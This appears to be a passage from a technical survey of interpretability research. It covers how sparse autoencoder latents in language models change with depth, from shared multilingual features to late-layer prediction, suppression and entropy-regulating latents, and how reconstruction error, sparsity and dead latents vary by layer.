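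The model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English is the most direct evidence that a shared space doesn't require English, but it doesn't show that the space is neutral in models trained mostly on English. In their other models, the overlap between language-specific latents and English ones grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model's hidden vectors were closer to its English ones for widely used languages than for languages with less training text. Closeness alone is ambiguous, since two languages can be close because both are close to a common representation.

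The Anthropic researchers found a more specific advantage for English in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The multilingual latents for producing a word meaning "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. Those languages relied more on additional latents that specify the output language. On this account, the middle representation is shared but English is the default output. This explains why English words appear in the logit lens without assuming that the model first translates its input into English.

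The dictionaries may also exaggerate sharing. Gemma Scope's training text was mainly English, so its latents are those that best reconstruct English. When the model reads Thai, the dictionary has to describe the activations with these latents or leave part of them out. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measures the second possibility with the score

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

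where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction. If $h$ has length 10 and the error has length 3, the score is 0.7, and changing the latents can't affect what lies in the error. Content specific to Thai could be hidden there while the latents that Thai shares with English remain visible. Brinkmann and colleagues, who also trained on mostly English text, checked that their dictionaries reconstruct other languages well. Harrasse and colleagues avoided the problem by training their transcoders on equal amounts of all five languages, and they still found the most sharing in the middle.

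### Features that respond to text and pictures

Pictures and text have no tokens in common, so a latent that responds to both is even less likely to depend on wording. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported such latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. One activates on both photographs and written mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others respond to text and images about the brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, or transport infrastructure such as tunnels and ferries.

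Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries only on text, so the training couldn't have favoured directions that text and images share. The agreement must therefore come from the model, which makes the result more convincing. But the evidence for images consists of a few selected examples, which can't show what share of the latents respond to both text and images. For text, a second model rated about 1,000 activations of each of these four latents against its description, and the strongest activations consistently matched. The team did not report a comparable score for images.

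They also can't show a trend with depth, because all three dictionaries cover the middle layer. The overlap measure for translations would work here too. A researcher could show the model a picture and a written description of it, measure the overlap between their active latents at each layer, and subtract the picture's overlap with descriptions of unrelated pictures.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* gives an audio example of content that crosses between forms of input, though it uses a lens rather than dictionaries. While the model processed a recording of a roar, "lion" ranked high throughout the middle layers at the audio positions, and the model correctly identified the animal. When the model received only its own written caption of the clip, "lion" was almost absent and it answered "Wolf".

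Early layers may behave differently with pictures than with translations. In many open vision-language models, a separate image encoder, often CLIP, processes the picture before the language model receives it. The picture vectors that enter the first layer can therefore already represent objects, while the text vectors represent only tokens and, in some models, their positions. A picture and its description could overlap little in the early layers because the text is still less abstract than the picture, not because both are at a shallow stage.

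## Late layers: predicting, suppressing and calibrating the next token

A latent's effect on the next token is easier to calculate near the output, because few or no layers remain to transform its contribution. Much of what researchers know about late latents therefore comes from decoder directions rather than the texts that activate them.

### From a decoder direction to probabilities

Take a latent in the last layer with activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$. It contributes $a\,d$ to the stream, which changes the logits by

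$$\Delta z = \frac{a}{s}\,W_U d,$$

where $s$ is the number by which the final normalization divides the vector. The entries of $W_U d$ are the latent's logit-lens scores, also called its logit weights.

Suppose $s$ is 1 and the vocabulary has four tokens, including two years and an opening parenthesis. Latent A has a logit weight of 1 for each year and 0 for the other tokens. Latent B has a logit weight of −1.5 for the parenthesis and 0 for the other tokens. Both have an activation of 2, so A adds 2 to each year's logit and B subtracts 3 from the parenthesis's logit.

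| Token | Logit without A or B | Probability without A or B | With A | With A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1969" | 1 | 13% | 37% | 42% |
| "1970" | 1 | 13% | 37% | 42% |
| "the" | 2 | 37% | 13% | 15% |
| "(" | 2 | 37% | 13% | 1% |

Latent B leaves the logits of the years unchanged but still makes the years more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The effect of a latent grows exponentially with its activation. Latent A multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of "1969" and "the" by about 7 at an activation of 2, and would multiply it by about 55 at an activation of 4.

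Logit weights leave out any effect through later layers, and in Gemma 2 they also leave out the soft cap that limits large logits before the softmax. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) therefore uses logit weights in Gemma 2 2B only to describe the shape of a latent's effect, and doesn't compare their size between model families.

### Three shapes of effect

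A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so researchers summarize a latent's logit weights by their distribution. If the weights $w$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\text{skewness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right].$$

The mean is uninformative because a softmax depends only on differences between logits. The standard deviation measures how far the latent moves logits relative to one another. Skewness is positive if the extreme weights are mostly positive and negative if they are mostly negative. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a few extreme weights account for most of the variance. Some papers, such as *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), subtract 3 so that a normal distribution has a value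 of zero.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses these statistics to define three types of feed-forward neuron. The table gives an idealized version of each type for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, along with the paper's example from GPT-2 medium.

| Type | Idealized weights | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis | Example in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
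| Prediction | +1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.1 | 9.8 | 98 | promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | −1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.1 | −9.8 | 98 | suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | +1 for 500 tokens, −1 for 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the others |

The team calculated the statistics for every neuron in five versions of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random start. In all five, prediction neurons became more common after about the midpoint of the network, but at the very end suppression neurons abruptly became the more common type. GPT-2's tied embeddings could have caused this pattern, but five Pythia models, whose embeddings are not tied, gave largely the same result.

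Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, use this shift to divide the second half of the network into two stages. In the first, prediction ensembling, many components jointly turn features that represent meaning into candidate next tokens. In the second, residual sharpening, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the last layer removes features that are no longer useful. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap.

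*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) repeats the count on newer models, including some that run the same block of layers several times. In most of these looped models, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once. This suggests that these neurons appear where the model converts its vector into tokens, rather than in the second half of any stack of layers. Ouro is an exception, with these neurons in its repeated block as well. According to the paper, the first layers of each later loop then have to convert the vector back from a form close to tokens.

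### The same types in dictionaries

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the same statistics to the latents of a residual stream dictionary for GPT-2 small. Their partition latents separate tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter, and in the clearest cases the distribution of weights has two peaks. Their prediction latents promote sets such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in a particular form. They also describe a group with low standard deviation and very high kurtosis, which includes latents for closing a bracket or a quotation.

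Bloom and Lin's suppression latents differ from Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons. The latents have negative skewness but low kurtosis, so their effect is spread over many tokens instead of concentrated on a few. Bloom and Lin suspect that these latents are partition latents for more specific contexts. Counts of suppression latents and suppression neurons would therefore not be comparable.

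Bloom and Lin published plots of skewness and kurtosis for every layer, but they analysed only layer 8 of 12 and set no thresholds for counting the types. The best evidence for counts by layer is Liu and Deng's share of latents with coherent token lists, which rises to more than half in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The curve's shape hardly depends on the exact thresholds. Liu and Deng also used a language model to judge, without labels, 1,000 latents that passed and 1,000 that failed at each of eight depths. Agreement between the model's judgments and their classification averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

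This supports the prediction that latents for particular next tokens are most common in the last third of the layers, at least in Llama. In Gemma 2, the share is also high in early layers, and tied embeddings make the count ambiguous. The method uses only the ten tokens each latent promotes most, so it would miss a latent if only the tokens it suppresses form a coherent list. It therefore can't show whether suppression becomes more common than prediction in dictionaries, as it does among neurons.

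### Why the activating text can be unclear

Passages that activate a late latent may have nothing in common except the kind of token that is likely to come next. Latent 5382 in Bloom and Lin's dictionary promotes verbs ending in "-ing". These verbs can follow "without", "by" or "she was" in a text on any subject, so a reader who looks only for a shared topic or preceding word could miss the pattern.

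The short lists of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia can be just as unhelpful. The role of latent 4467 isn't obvious from its page, but when Bloom and Lin plotted all its logit weights and separated tokens that start with a space from those that don't, they saw that it promotes tokens without an initial space. Latent 89 appeared to promote pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full distribution showed that it promotes words in capitals generally.

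To find such patterns without inspecting each latent, Bloom and Lin borrowed a test from genetics:

1. Choose a set of tokens in advance, such as all tokens in capitals.
2. Rank the whole vocabulary by the latent's logit weights.
3. Go down the ranking, raising a running total at each token in the set and lowering it at each token outside the set.
4. Look for an unusually high total, which means that the set is concentrated near the top.

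The test can find only sets that the researcher has thought of, and mistakes in a set affect the result. The software that compiled the "-ing" verbs wrongly included "Viking", "Ring" and "String". Latent 5382 doesn't promote these words, which suggests that its effect depends on verb form and not just spelling.

A latent with clear logit weights may not be for prediction. Latent 18206 promotes girls' names, but it activates especially strongly on the last piece of a split female name, such as "ole" in "Carole", and doesn't activate on "ole" alone. Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, the promoted names may reflect the word the model has just assembled instead of the word it expects next.

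A latent may still be interpretable when the ordinary logit lens gives no coherent list of tokens for it. *Query Lens* finds coherent lists for some of these latents by extending the logit lens to the inputs that activate a latent and to effects that pass through later parts of the model.

### Latents for the first letter of the next token

Sun and colleagues also examined the dictionary for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they listed the 100 tokens it promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. They called a latent an alphabet latent if at least 90% of the tokens in either list began with the same character, ignoring leading spaces.

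They found 114 alphabet latents in the last layer, and 21 of them are dense. Those 21 make up about 20% of the layer's dense latents, but all 114 are only 0.7% of the dictionary's 16,384 latents. No other layer has dense alphabet latents.

One latent, active on 16% of tokens, affects tokens that begin with "r", such as "rb", "RI" and "RS". Others are narrower, such as one for words beginning with "br" that is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this range to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a broad feature among several more specific latents.

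A standard display of activating text would obscure this role because it highlights the token where the latent is active, while the relevant letter is in the next token. Checking the next token might not reveal a simple rule either. The latent for "u" is active on 11% of tokens, but far fewer English words begin with "u", so most of its activations must come before other letters. In those places, it may lower the probability of "u" words or raise it slightly. Sun and colleagues' classification doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because it counts promotion and suppression together.

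### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

Another group of dense latents at layer 25 has almost no direct effect on which tokens become more likely. Earlier work on neurons explains why. In the last layer of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with unusually large output weights but the smallest variation in logit weights of any neuron in the model. Training penalizes large weights, so the neuron probably had a function that its logit weights didn't reveal. When the researchers increased the neuron's activation, the output probabilities became more even, but the correct token's rank stayed largely the same.

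Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how this happens. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks the unembedding matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along it. GPT-2 small has 768 of these directions, and the singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an approximate null space, where even a long vector hardly changes the logits. The neurons in question, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively into this space.

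They affect the output through the final normalization. In models that use RMSNorm, such as Gemma 2 and Llama, it works as follows:

1. The final vector is $x = u + n$, where $n$ lies in the null space and $u$ contains everything else.
2. RMSNorm divides $x$ by the root mean square of its entries, $\text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_i x_i^2}$, where $D$ is the number of entries. A longer $n$ makes this divisor larger.
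3. The unembedding nearly ignores $n$, so the logits are approximately

$$z \approx \frac{W_U u}{\text{RMS}(u+n)}.$$

4. A larger divisor shrinks all the logits by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the softmax gives a more even distribution, which has higher entropy.

Suppose $u$ has length 3, $n$ is zero and the logits of three tokens are 5, 2.5 and 0. The probabilities are 92%, 7.5% and 0.6%, with an entropy of 0.44 bits. If the model adds an $n$ of length 4, the whole vector has length 5. The logits shrink to three fifths of their size, or 3, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 79%, 17.5% and 3.9%. The entropy roughly doubles to 0.90 bits, but the first token is still the most likely.

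To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the replacement while keeping the normalization's divisor at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two changes in loss were about the same. For six entropy neurons, much of the change disappeared when the divisor couldn't change. The team also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

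Sun and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in the layer 25 dictionary. They calculated how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the smallest singular values. For 99.6% of latents, this part was less than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length. They call the rest nullspace latents. Of these, 75% are dense, and those dense ones make up 40% of all dense latents at the layer. A latent can pass this threshold even if it mainly reads other directions, since 0.2 of a vector's length is only 4% of its squared length.

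For the ablation test, the team used latents with a share above 0.3. They set the residual stream's value along each latent's decoder direction to a constant and measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed. Some of these latents had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite, latent 13748, also correlated strongly with output entropy.

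Removing this pair lowered the entropy, so its net effect in the intact model is to make predictions less certain. The change in entropy was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalization scale. Freezing the scale would have made little difference if the pair worked mainly by promoting or suppressing particular tokens, so the result supports the same mechanism as in entropy neurons.

Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them track attention sinks, which are positions, such as the start of the text, that attract attention regardless of their content.

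Nullspace latents are hard to interpret from either the text that activates them or their logit weights. Their activations follow no obvious pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly "under-trained", meaning that the model rarely saw them during training. Latents that control entropy occur in late layers and affect the output, but they don't count towards the third prediction because that prediction is about particular next tokens.

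### Does late suppression correct, sharpen or hedge?

Suppose the earlier layers give "1969" a probability of 60% and "1970" 30%, and split the remaining 10% among a few unlikely words. Late suppression could correct a mistake by lowering the probability of "1969" enough for "1970" to overtake it. It could also sharpen the distribution by removing the unlikely words, or hedge by making "1969" less probable but leaving it in first place.

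Lad and colleagues favour the view that the last layer sharpens predictions. When they swapped the last two layers of Pythia models, the predictions became much less certain, which fits this view. But removing the first layer also made predictions very uncertain, so the uncertainty may simply be a sign of damage. In GPT-2 models, the same swap left most predictions unchanged.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes in 12 models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The two directions tended to be similar in early to middle layers, so neurons there strengthened what they detected, and opposed in the last layers, so neurons there removed it. They tentatively connect this removal with sharpening, but it's impossible to tell from the weights alone whether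 the removed content was wrong, obsolete or correct. The trend may not extend to GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found that its most frequently active neurons tend to write against what they read, and most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network.

The activity of suppression neurons fits hedging better than removing wrong answers. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons activate far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is often active just before a year. Hedging would explain this if the earlier layers were overconfident. Suppose they give years a probability of 80% in contexts where a year follows only 60% of the time. Lowering the estimate to 60% increases the loss when a year follows, but reduces it enough in the other 40% of cases to lower the average loss. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that prediction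 and suppression neurons for the same tokens combine into a better calibrated estimate.

Stolfo and colleagues observed hedging directly in one of GPT-2 small's entropy neurons. The neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very high losses when the model was confidently wrong. They also gave the model 100-token passages followed by exact copies, so the next token was easy to predict during the repetition. The neuron became more active there, and preventing this increase reduced the output's entropy by up to 70%. Part of the neuron's activity came from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

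The same team found neurons that calibrate the output in another way, by changing every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The model otherwise predicts common tokens too often, so this brings its output closer to the overall frequencies of tokens.

Late suppression can also do harm. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines models counting characters. Probes could detect the correct count in the models' internal representations, but the later layers increasingly suppressed it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer lowered the correct answer's probability relative to wrong answers by about 4% on average. The last layer's attention heads lowered it by another 9% and its MLP by 8%. This is a single task, so it can't show how often late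 suppression is harmful.

These experiments tested neurons and whole blocks, so they don't establish what suppression latents do. A suppression latent in a residual stream dictionary doesn't show which layer wrote the content it represents or what the model would have predicted without it. Researchers could test the effect of these latents by removing them while the model processes ordinary text. If the latents correct errors, the correct token should be the top prediction less often after they are removed. If they only sharpen the distribution, the correct token should remain the top prediction while unlikely tokens gain probability. If they lower the model's confidence, removing them should raise it, which would reduce loss when the top prediction is right and increase loss when it is wrong.

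## Reconstruction error, sparsity and dead latents by layer

Counts of latent types at different depths are comparable only if the dictionaries represent their layers about equally well. If one layer's dictionary leaves 1% of the variance unexplained and another's leaves 9%, the second count leaves out more of what the model represents at that layer. The usual measures of quality (FVU, delta loss, L0 and the share of dead latents) all change with depth, partly because of the model and partly because of how researchers train the dictionaries.

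### Figures for every layer of GPT-2 small

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports all four measures for each layer. The 12 autoencoders have about 25,000 latents each and use ReLU with an L1 penalty. Each is trained on the residual stream entering its layer, so the layer 0 results are for the embeddings.

The table converts Bloom's figures to the measures used here. Bloom rounds the model's own loss to 3.3, so the delta losses could all be too high or too low by the same amount, up to 0.05. This doesn't affect the differences between layers.

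| Layer | FVU | L0 | Dead latents | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 12 | 20.0% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 15 | 16.6% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 19 | 20.0% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 26 | 13.7% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 33 | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 44 | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 6.1% | 50 | 0% | 0.14 |
| 7 | 6.9% | 57 | 0% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 7.4% | 65 | 0% | 0.15 |
| 9 | 8.0% | 71 | 0% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 8.9% | 54 | 0% | 0.22 |
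| 11 | 6.7% | 59 | 0% | 0.27 |

FVU rises about tenfold up to layer 10. L0 rises until layer 9 and then drops. Nearly all the dead latents are in the first third of the network. Delta loss hardly changes from layer 4 to layer 9, although FVU almost doubles over those layers, and then rises in the last two layers.

### Longer vectors and a fixed penalty

Bloom used the same penalty weight $\lambda$ at every layer, while the vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth. This makes the penalty weaker in later layers. If the activations are $c$ times longer and the latents $c$ times stronger, the training loss becomes

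$$c^2\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda c\lVert f\rVert_1 = c^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\lVert f\rVert_1\right).$$

Tripling the length of the vectors therefore has the same effect as dividing the penalty by three.

A latent that represents a component of strength $a$ with activation $f$ adds $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ to the loss. This is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, the latent stays off for a component of strength 0.8. At a later layer where the model's activation vectors are three times longer, the same component has strength 2.4 and the latent is active at 1.4, so L0 goes up although the model represents nothing new.

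Bloom accepts that this would explain the rise in L0. The L1 penalty figures also fit the explanation. Dividing them by L0 gives the average strength of an active latent, which is about 2.8 at both layer 1 and layer 9. The longer vectors in between seem to contain more latents of similar strength, as expected if growth in vector length lifts weak components over a fixed threshold.

Two results in the table run opposite to this effect, so they are better evidence about the model. A weaker penalty should reduce the error, but FVU rises until layer 10. It should also increase L0, but L0 falls from 71 to 54 between layers 9 and 10, while the average strength of an active latent jumps to 4.0. The activations near the output seem to consist of fewer, stronger components.

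Lieberum and colleagues avoided the problem in Gemma Scope by rescaling the activations of every layer to the same mean squared length. Rescaling mattered even more for their JumpReLU dictionaries, because the penalty there is the number of active latents, which doesn't grow with the length of the vectors. Without rescaling, tripling that length would divide the effective penalty by nine.

### Equal error, unequal loss

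Layers 7 and 11 of GPT-2 small have almost the same FVU, 6.9% and 6.7%, but their delta losses are 0.15 and 0.27. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction lowers the probability of the correct token by a geometric average of about 14% at layer 7 and 24% at layer 11.

One likely reason is that fewer layers remain after layer 11 to absorb the error. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the correct one leads by 1 logit. Its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Now the experimenter inserts reconstructions with the same FVU at two depths:

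- Near the output, the error goes almost directly into the logits and cuts the lead to 0.5. The probability falls to 62% and the loss rises to 0.47, a delta loss of 0.16.
- In the middle, later layers compensate for part of the error, and the lead only falls to 0.8. The probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37, a delta loss of 0.06.

In GPT-2 small, a reconstruction error of a given relative size seems to do the least harm in the middle layers. Dividing delta loss by FVU gives a rough measure of this harm. In Bloom's table, the ratio is about 0.06 per percentage point of FVU at layer 3, 0.02 at layers 7 to 9 and 0.04 at layer 11. The dictionary at layer 3 may just be a poor one, since its delta loss is higher than at either neighbouring layer, but the ratio also falls steadily from layer 4 to layer 9. Correction by later layers can't be the whole explanation, because it would make errors least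 harmful in the earliest layers. An early error leaves more layers to correct it, but more of the model's computation also depends on the faulty input.

FVU also counts error equally in every direction of the residual stream, although some directions affect the model's output more than others. According to earlier work cited by Sun and colleagues, directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero account for a substantial part of the stream's length. For example, if 40% of the variance at a late layer were in those directions, a dictionary with an FVU of 7% could have all its error there and hardly change which token is ranked first. Another dictionary with the same FVU could have all its error in the remaining 60% and lose almost 12% of the variance that matters for the choice of token.

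### What each sparsity rule holds constant

In GPT-2 small, both reconstruction error and sparsity vary between layers because Bloom held only the sparsity penalty fixed across them. Other suites of autoencoders fix different quantities, which changes the curves that can be plotted by layer.

The same difference between layers can show up as reconstruction error with TopK and as a change in L0 with JumpReLU. Suppose a typical activation has 40 equally strong components at one layer and 80 at another, all at right angles, and the dictionaries have learned them all. TopK with $K = 40$ reconstructs the first layer perfectly but loses half the variance at the second. JumpReLU with thresholds just below the strength of the components reconstructs both layers perfectly, with an L0 of 40 at the first and 80 at the second.

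The model card *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, for example, describes 30 TopK dictionaries, one for each layer of a small model, all with a $K$ of 50. L0 averages 46.4. It can be lower than $K$ because some versions of TopK keep only positive values, and a token may have fewer than 50 of them. Although $K$ is the same at every layer, the unexplained variance ranges from 1.1% at layer 11 to 12.7% at layer 29, the last. These figures are the uploader's own and come from one training run, so they are weaker evidence than results from a published study.

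| Suite | Date | Model | Latents per dictionary | Sparsity rule | Held constant across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's set | 2024 | GPT-2 small | about 25,000 | ReLU with L1 | penalty |
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 16K to 131K | JumpReLU | length of activations |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K, 128K | TopK, then a threshold | average L0 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes | 16K, 256K | JumpReLU | target for L0 |
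| *Qwen-Scope* | 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K | TopK | $K$ |
| SmolLM2 suite | undated | SmolLM2-135M | 18,432 | TopK | $K$ |

JumpReLU doesn't always leave L0 free. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the penalty on the number of active latents with

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L^\star\right)^2,$$

where $L^\star$ is a target. With a target of 100, having 80 active latents costs as much as having 120, so training pulls the number towards 100 from both sides. The dictionaries that cover every layer have targets of 10 or 100. Their L0 should therefore be nearly the same at all depths, as with TopK, and only the error can show that some layers are harder to represent than others.

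When L0 and FVU both differ between layers, a fair comparison needs several dictionaries per layer. For example, if layer A has a dictionary with an L0 of 50 and an FVU of 20%, and layer B has one with an L0 of 100 and an FVU of 15%, we can't tell which layer is harder to reconstruct. If layer B also has a dictionary with an L0 of 40 and an FVU of 30%, linear interpolation between its two dictionaries gives an FVU of 27.5% at an L0 of 50. This is higher than layer A's 20%, so layer B is harder to reconstruct at equal sparsity.

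Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at several sparsity levels. For evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they plotted reconstruction error against L0 rather than tabulating it, and they describe performance as consistent, with smooth changes through the models. These results give no sign of an abrupt boundary between stages, though what the latents represent could change more sharply than reconstruction quality does.

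The length and content of the test text also affect the figures. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error was close to zero at the start of a text and rose quickly over the next few tokens. In the residual stream, it kept rising before levelling off. They found similar curves at other layers. A suite tested on short texts would therefore look better than one tested on long texts. Among the kinds of text they compared, delta loss was lowest for mathematics exercises and highest for multilingual parliamentary proceedings, possibly because the training text was mostly English.

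### Are more features active in the middle?

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, studied how many features it takes to represent an activation at each layer of four small BERT models, an older type of transformer that fills in missing words. They ran the models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and built a dictionary for each layer with 16 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions.

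They used sparse coding, which learns a dictionary but no encoder. To represent a vector, the procedure picks the direction that matches it best, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats the search on what is left, until no remaining direction is worth its penalty. If $D$ is the matrix of directions and $\alpha$ the list of coefficients, the procedure tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - D\alpha\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1.$$

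On artificial data where the true number of features was known, L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, was too high because it included many weak coefficients. The team preferred a normalized loss, which is $\mathcal{L}$ divided by the product of $\lambda$ and the largest coefficient, with averages over all vectors. If a vector has coefficients of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, the normalized loss is 8/4, or 2, whereas L0 is 4. The normalized loss counts features in proportion to their strength and increases with reconstruction error. On the artificial data, it was close to the true number up to about 20 features and then levelled off.

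By this measure, activations were generally sparsest at the embedding layer, became less sparse with depth and then sparser again in the last layers. Deng, Tao and Benton suggest that deeper layers detect a growing number of higher-level features and that the final layers keep only what is needed to predict the next token. BERT fills in missing words instead, but the same reasoning could apply.

The team chose sparsity penalties that left at most 2% of the variance unexplained at every layer, so differences in difficulty between layers had to appear in the sparsity rather than in the error, as they do with TopK. However, each model used the same penalty for all its layers, so activations with larger norms could have made some layers look less sparse, as in GPT-2 small. The models also have at most eight layers, which leaves few points for plotting a trend with depth.

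L0 in GPT-2 small has roughly the same shape, rising from 12 to 71 and dropping near the output, though its peak is at layer 9 of 12, in the last third. Across two different methods and two kinds of model, then, the embeddings need the fewest features and the number falls again towards the end.

The SmolLM2 figures seem to contradict this. If the middle layers had the most features active at once, a fixed budget of 50 latents should leave the most error there, but the lowest error is at layer 11 of 30. This may be partly because a few tokens with very large activations can make FVU misleadingly low. Suppose the squared distance from the mean is 100,000 for one token in a thousand and 100 for each of the other 999. That one token then accounts for half the variance. A dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly but loses 10% of the variance of every other token has an FVU of only 5%.

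Lieberum and colleagues excluded the markers for the start and end of a text from their training data. For the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they also excluded the tokens that introduce the user's message, because those tokens have much larger activations than the rest. If the SmolLM2 figures include tokens like these and their activations are largest in the middle layers, the low error there would be little evidence of how well ordinary words are reconstructed. Measuring FVU separately for each token and then taking the median would avoid the problem.

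### Dense latents

L0 is the sum of the densities of all the latents in a dictionary, so a few dense latents can account for a considerable part of it. A latent active on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 to L0, as much as 300 latents each active on one token in a thousand. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the 21 dense alphabet latents make up about 20% of all dense latents, which puts the total at roughly 105. These 105 latents are 0.6% of the dictionary, but each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to L0.

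Sun and colleagues counted dense latents at every layer of this model, using thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%:

- In layers 0 to 4, the count spikes at some layers at the two lower thresholds but not at the two higher ones. Most of the extra latents are the ones that respond to parts of speech.
- In layers 5 to 23, the share of dense latents is nearly constant at every threshold.
- In the last two layers, 24 and 25, it rises.

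Sun and colleagues attribute the early spikes to chance in training. The late rise is better evidence of a change in the model. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the residual stream or from the training method. They removed all the directions that the dense latents span from the layer 25 activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. It had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new dictionary still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

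This shows that dense latents at layer 25 depend on something in the activations, but not that each latent matches one feature of the model. If two dense features are often active together, two latents that each mix them could represent them as well as one latent for each. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that some dense latents combine many sparse features. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

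The dense latents don't span the same directions throughout the model, even though their share stays constant in the middle layers. The team compared the subspaces spanned by latents active on more than 20% of tokens. These subspaces were similar across layers 0 to 4 and across layers 10 to 22, but the two groups differed from each other, and the last few layers differed from both. The analysis used one dictionary width and one sparsity level per layer. Since L0 is the sum of the latents' densities, differences in L0 between the chosen dictionaries could explain some of the differences in the number of dense latents.

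### Dead latents and outlier dimensions

A dictionary can have dead latents simply because it is larger than it needs to be. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, identify another cause that is already present before training starts. In some layers, a few entries of the activation vector are large and almost the same for every input. If $w_i$ is a latent's encoder direction and $\mu$ is the mean activation, the latent's value before the sparsity rule (with the biases at zero) is

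$$z_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for all inputs, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets about +10 from it, far more than the other entries can usually cancel, so the latent activates on every input. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never activates. Its encoder then receives no training signal, so further training can't make it activate.

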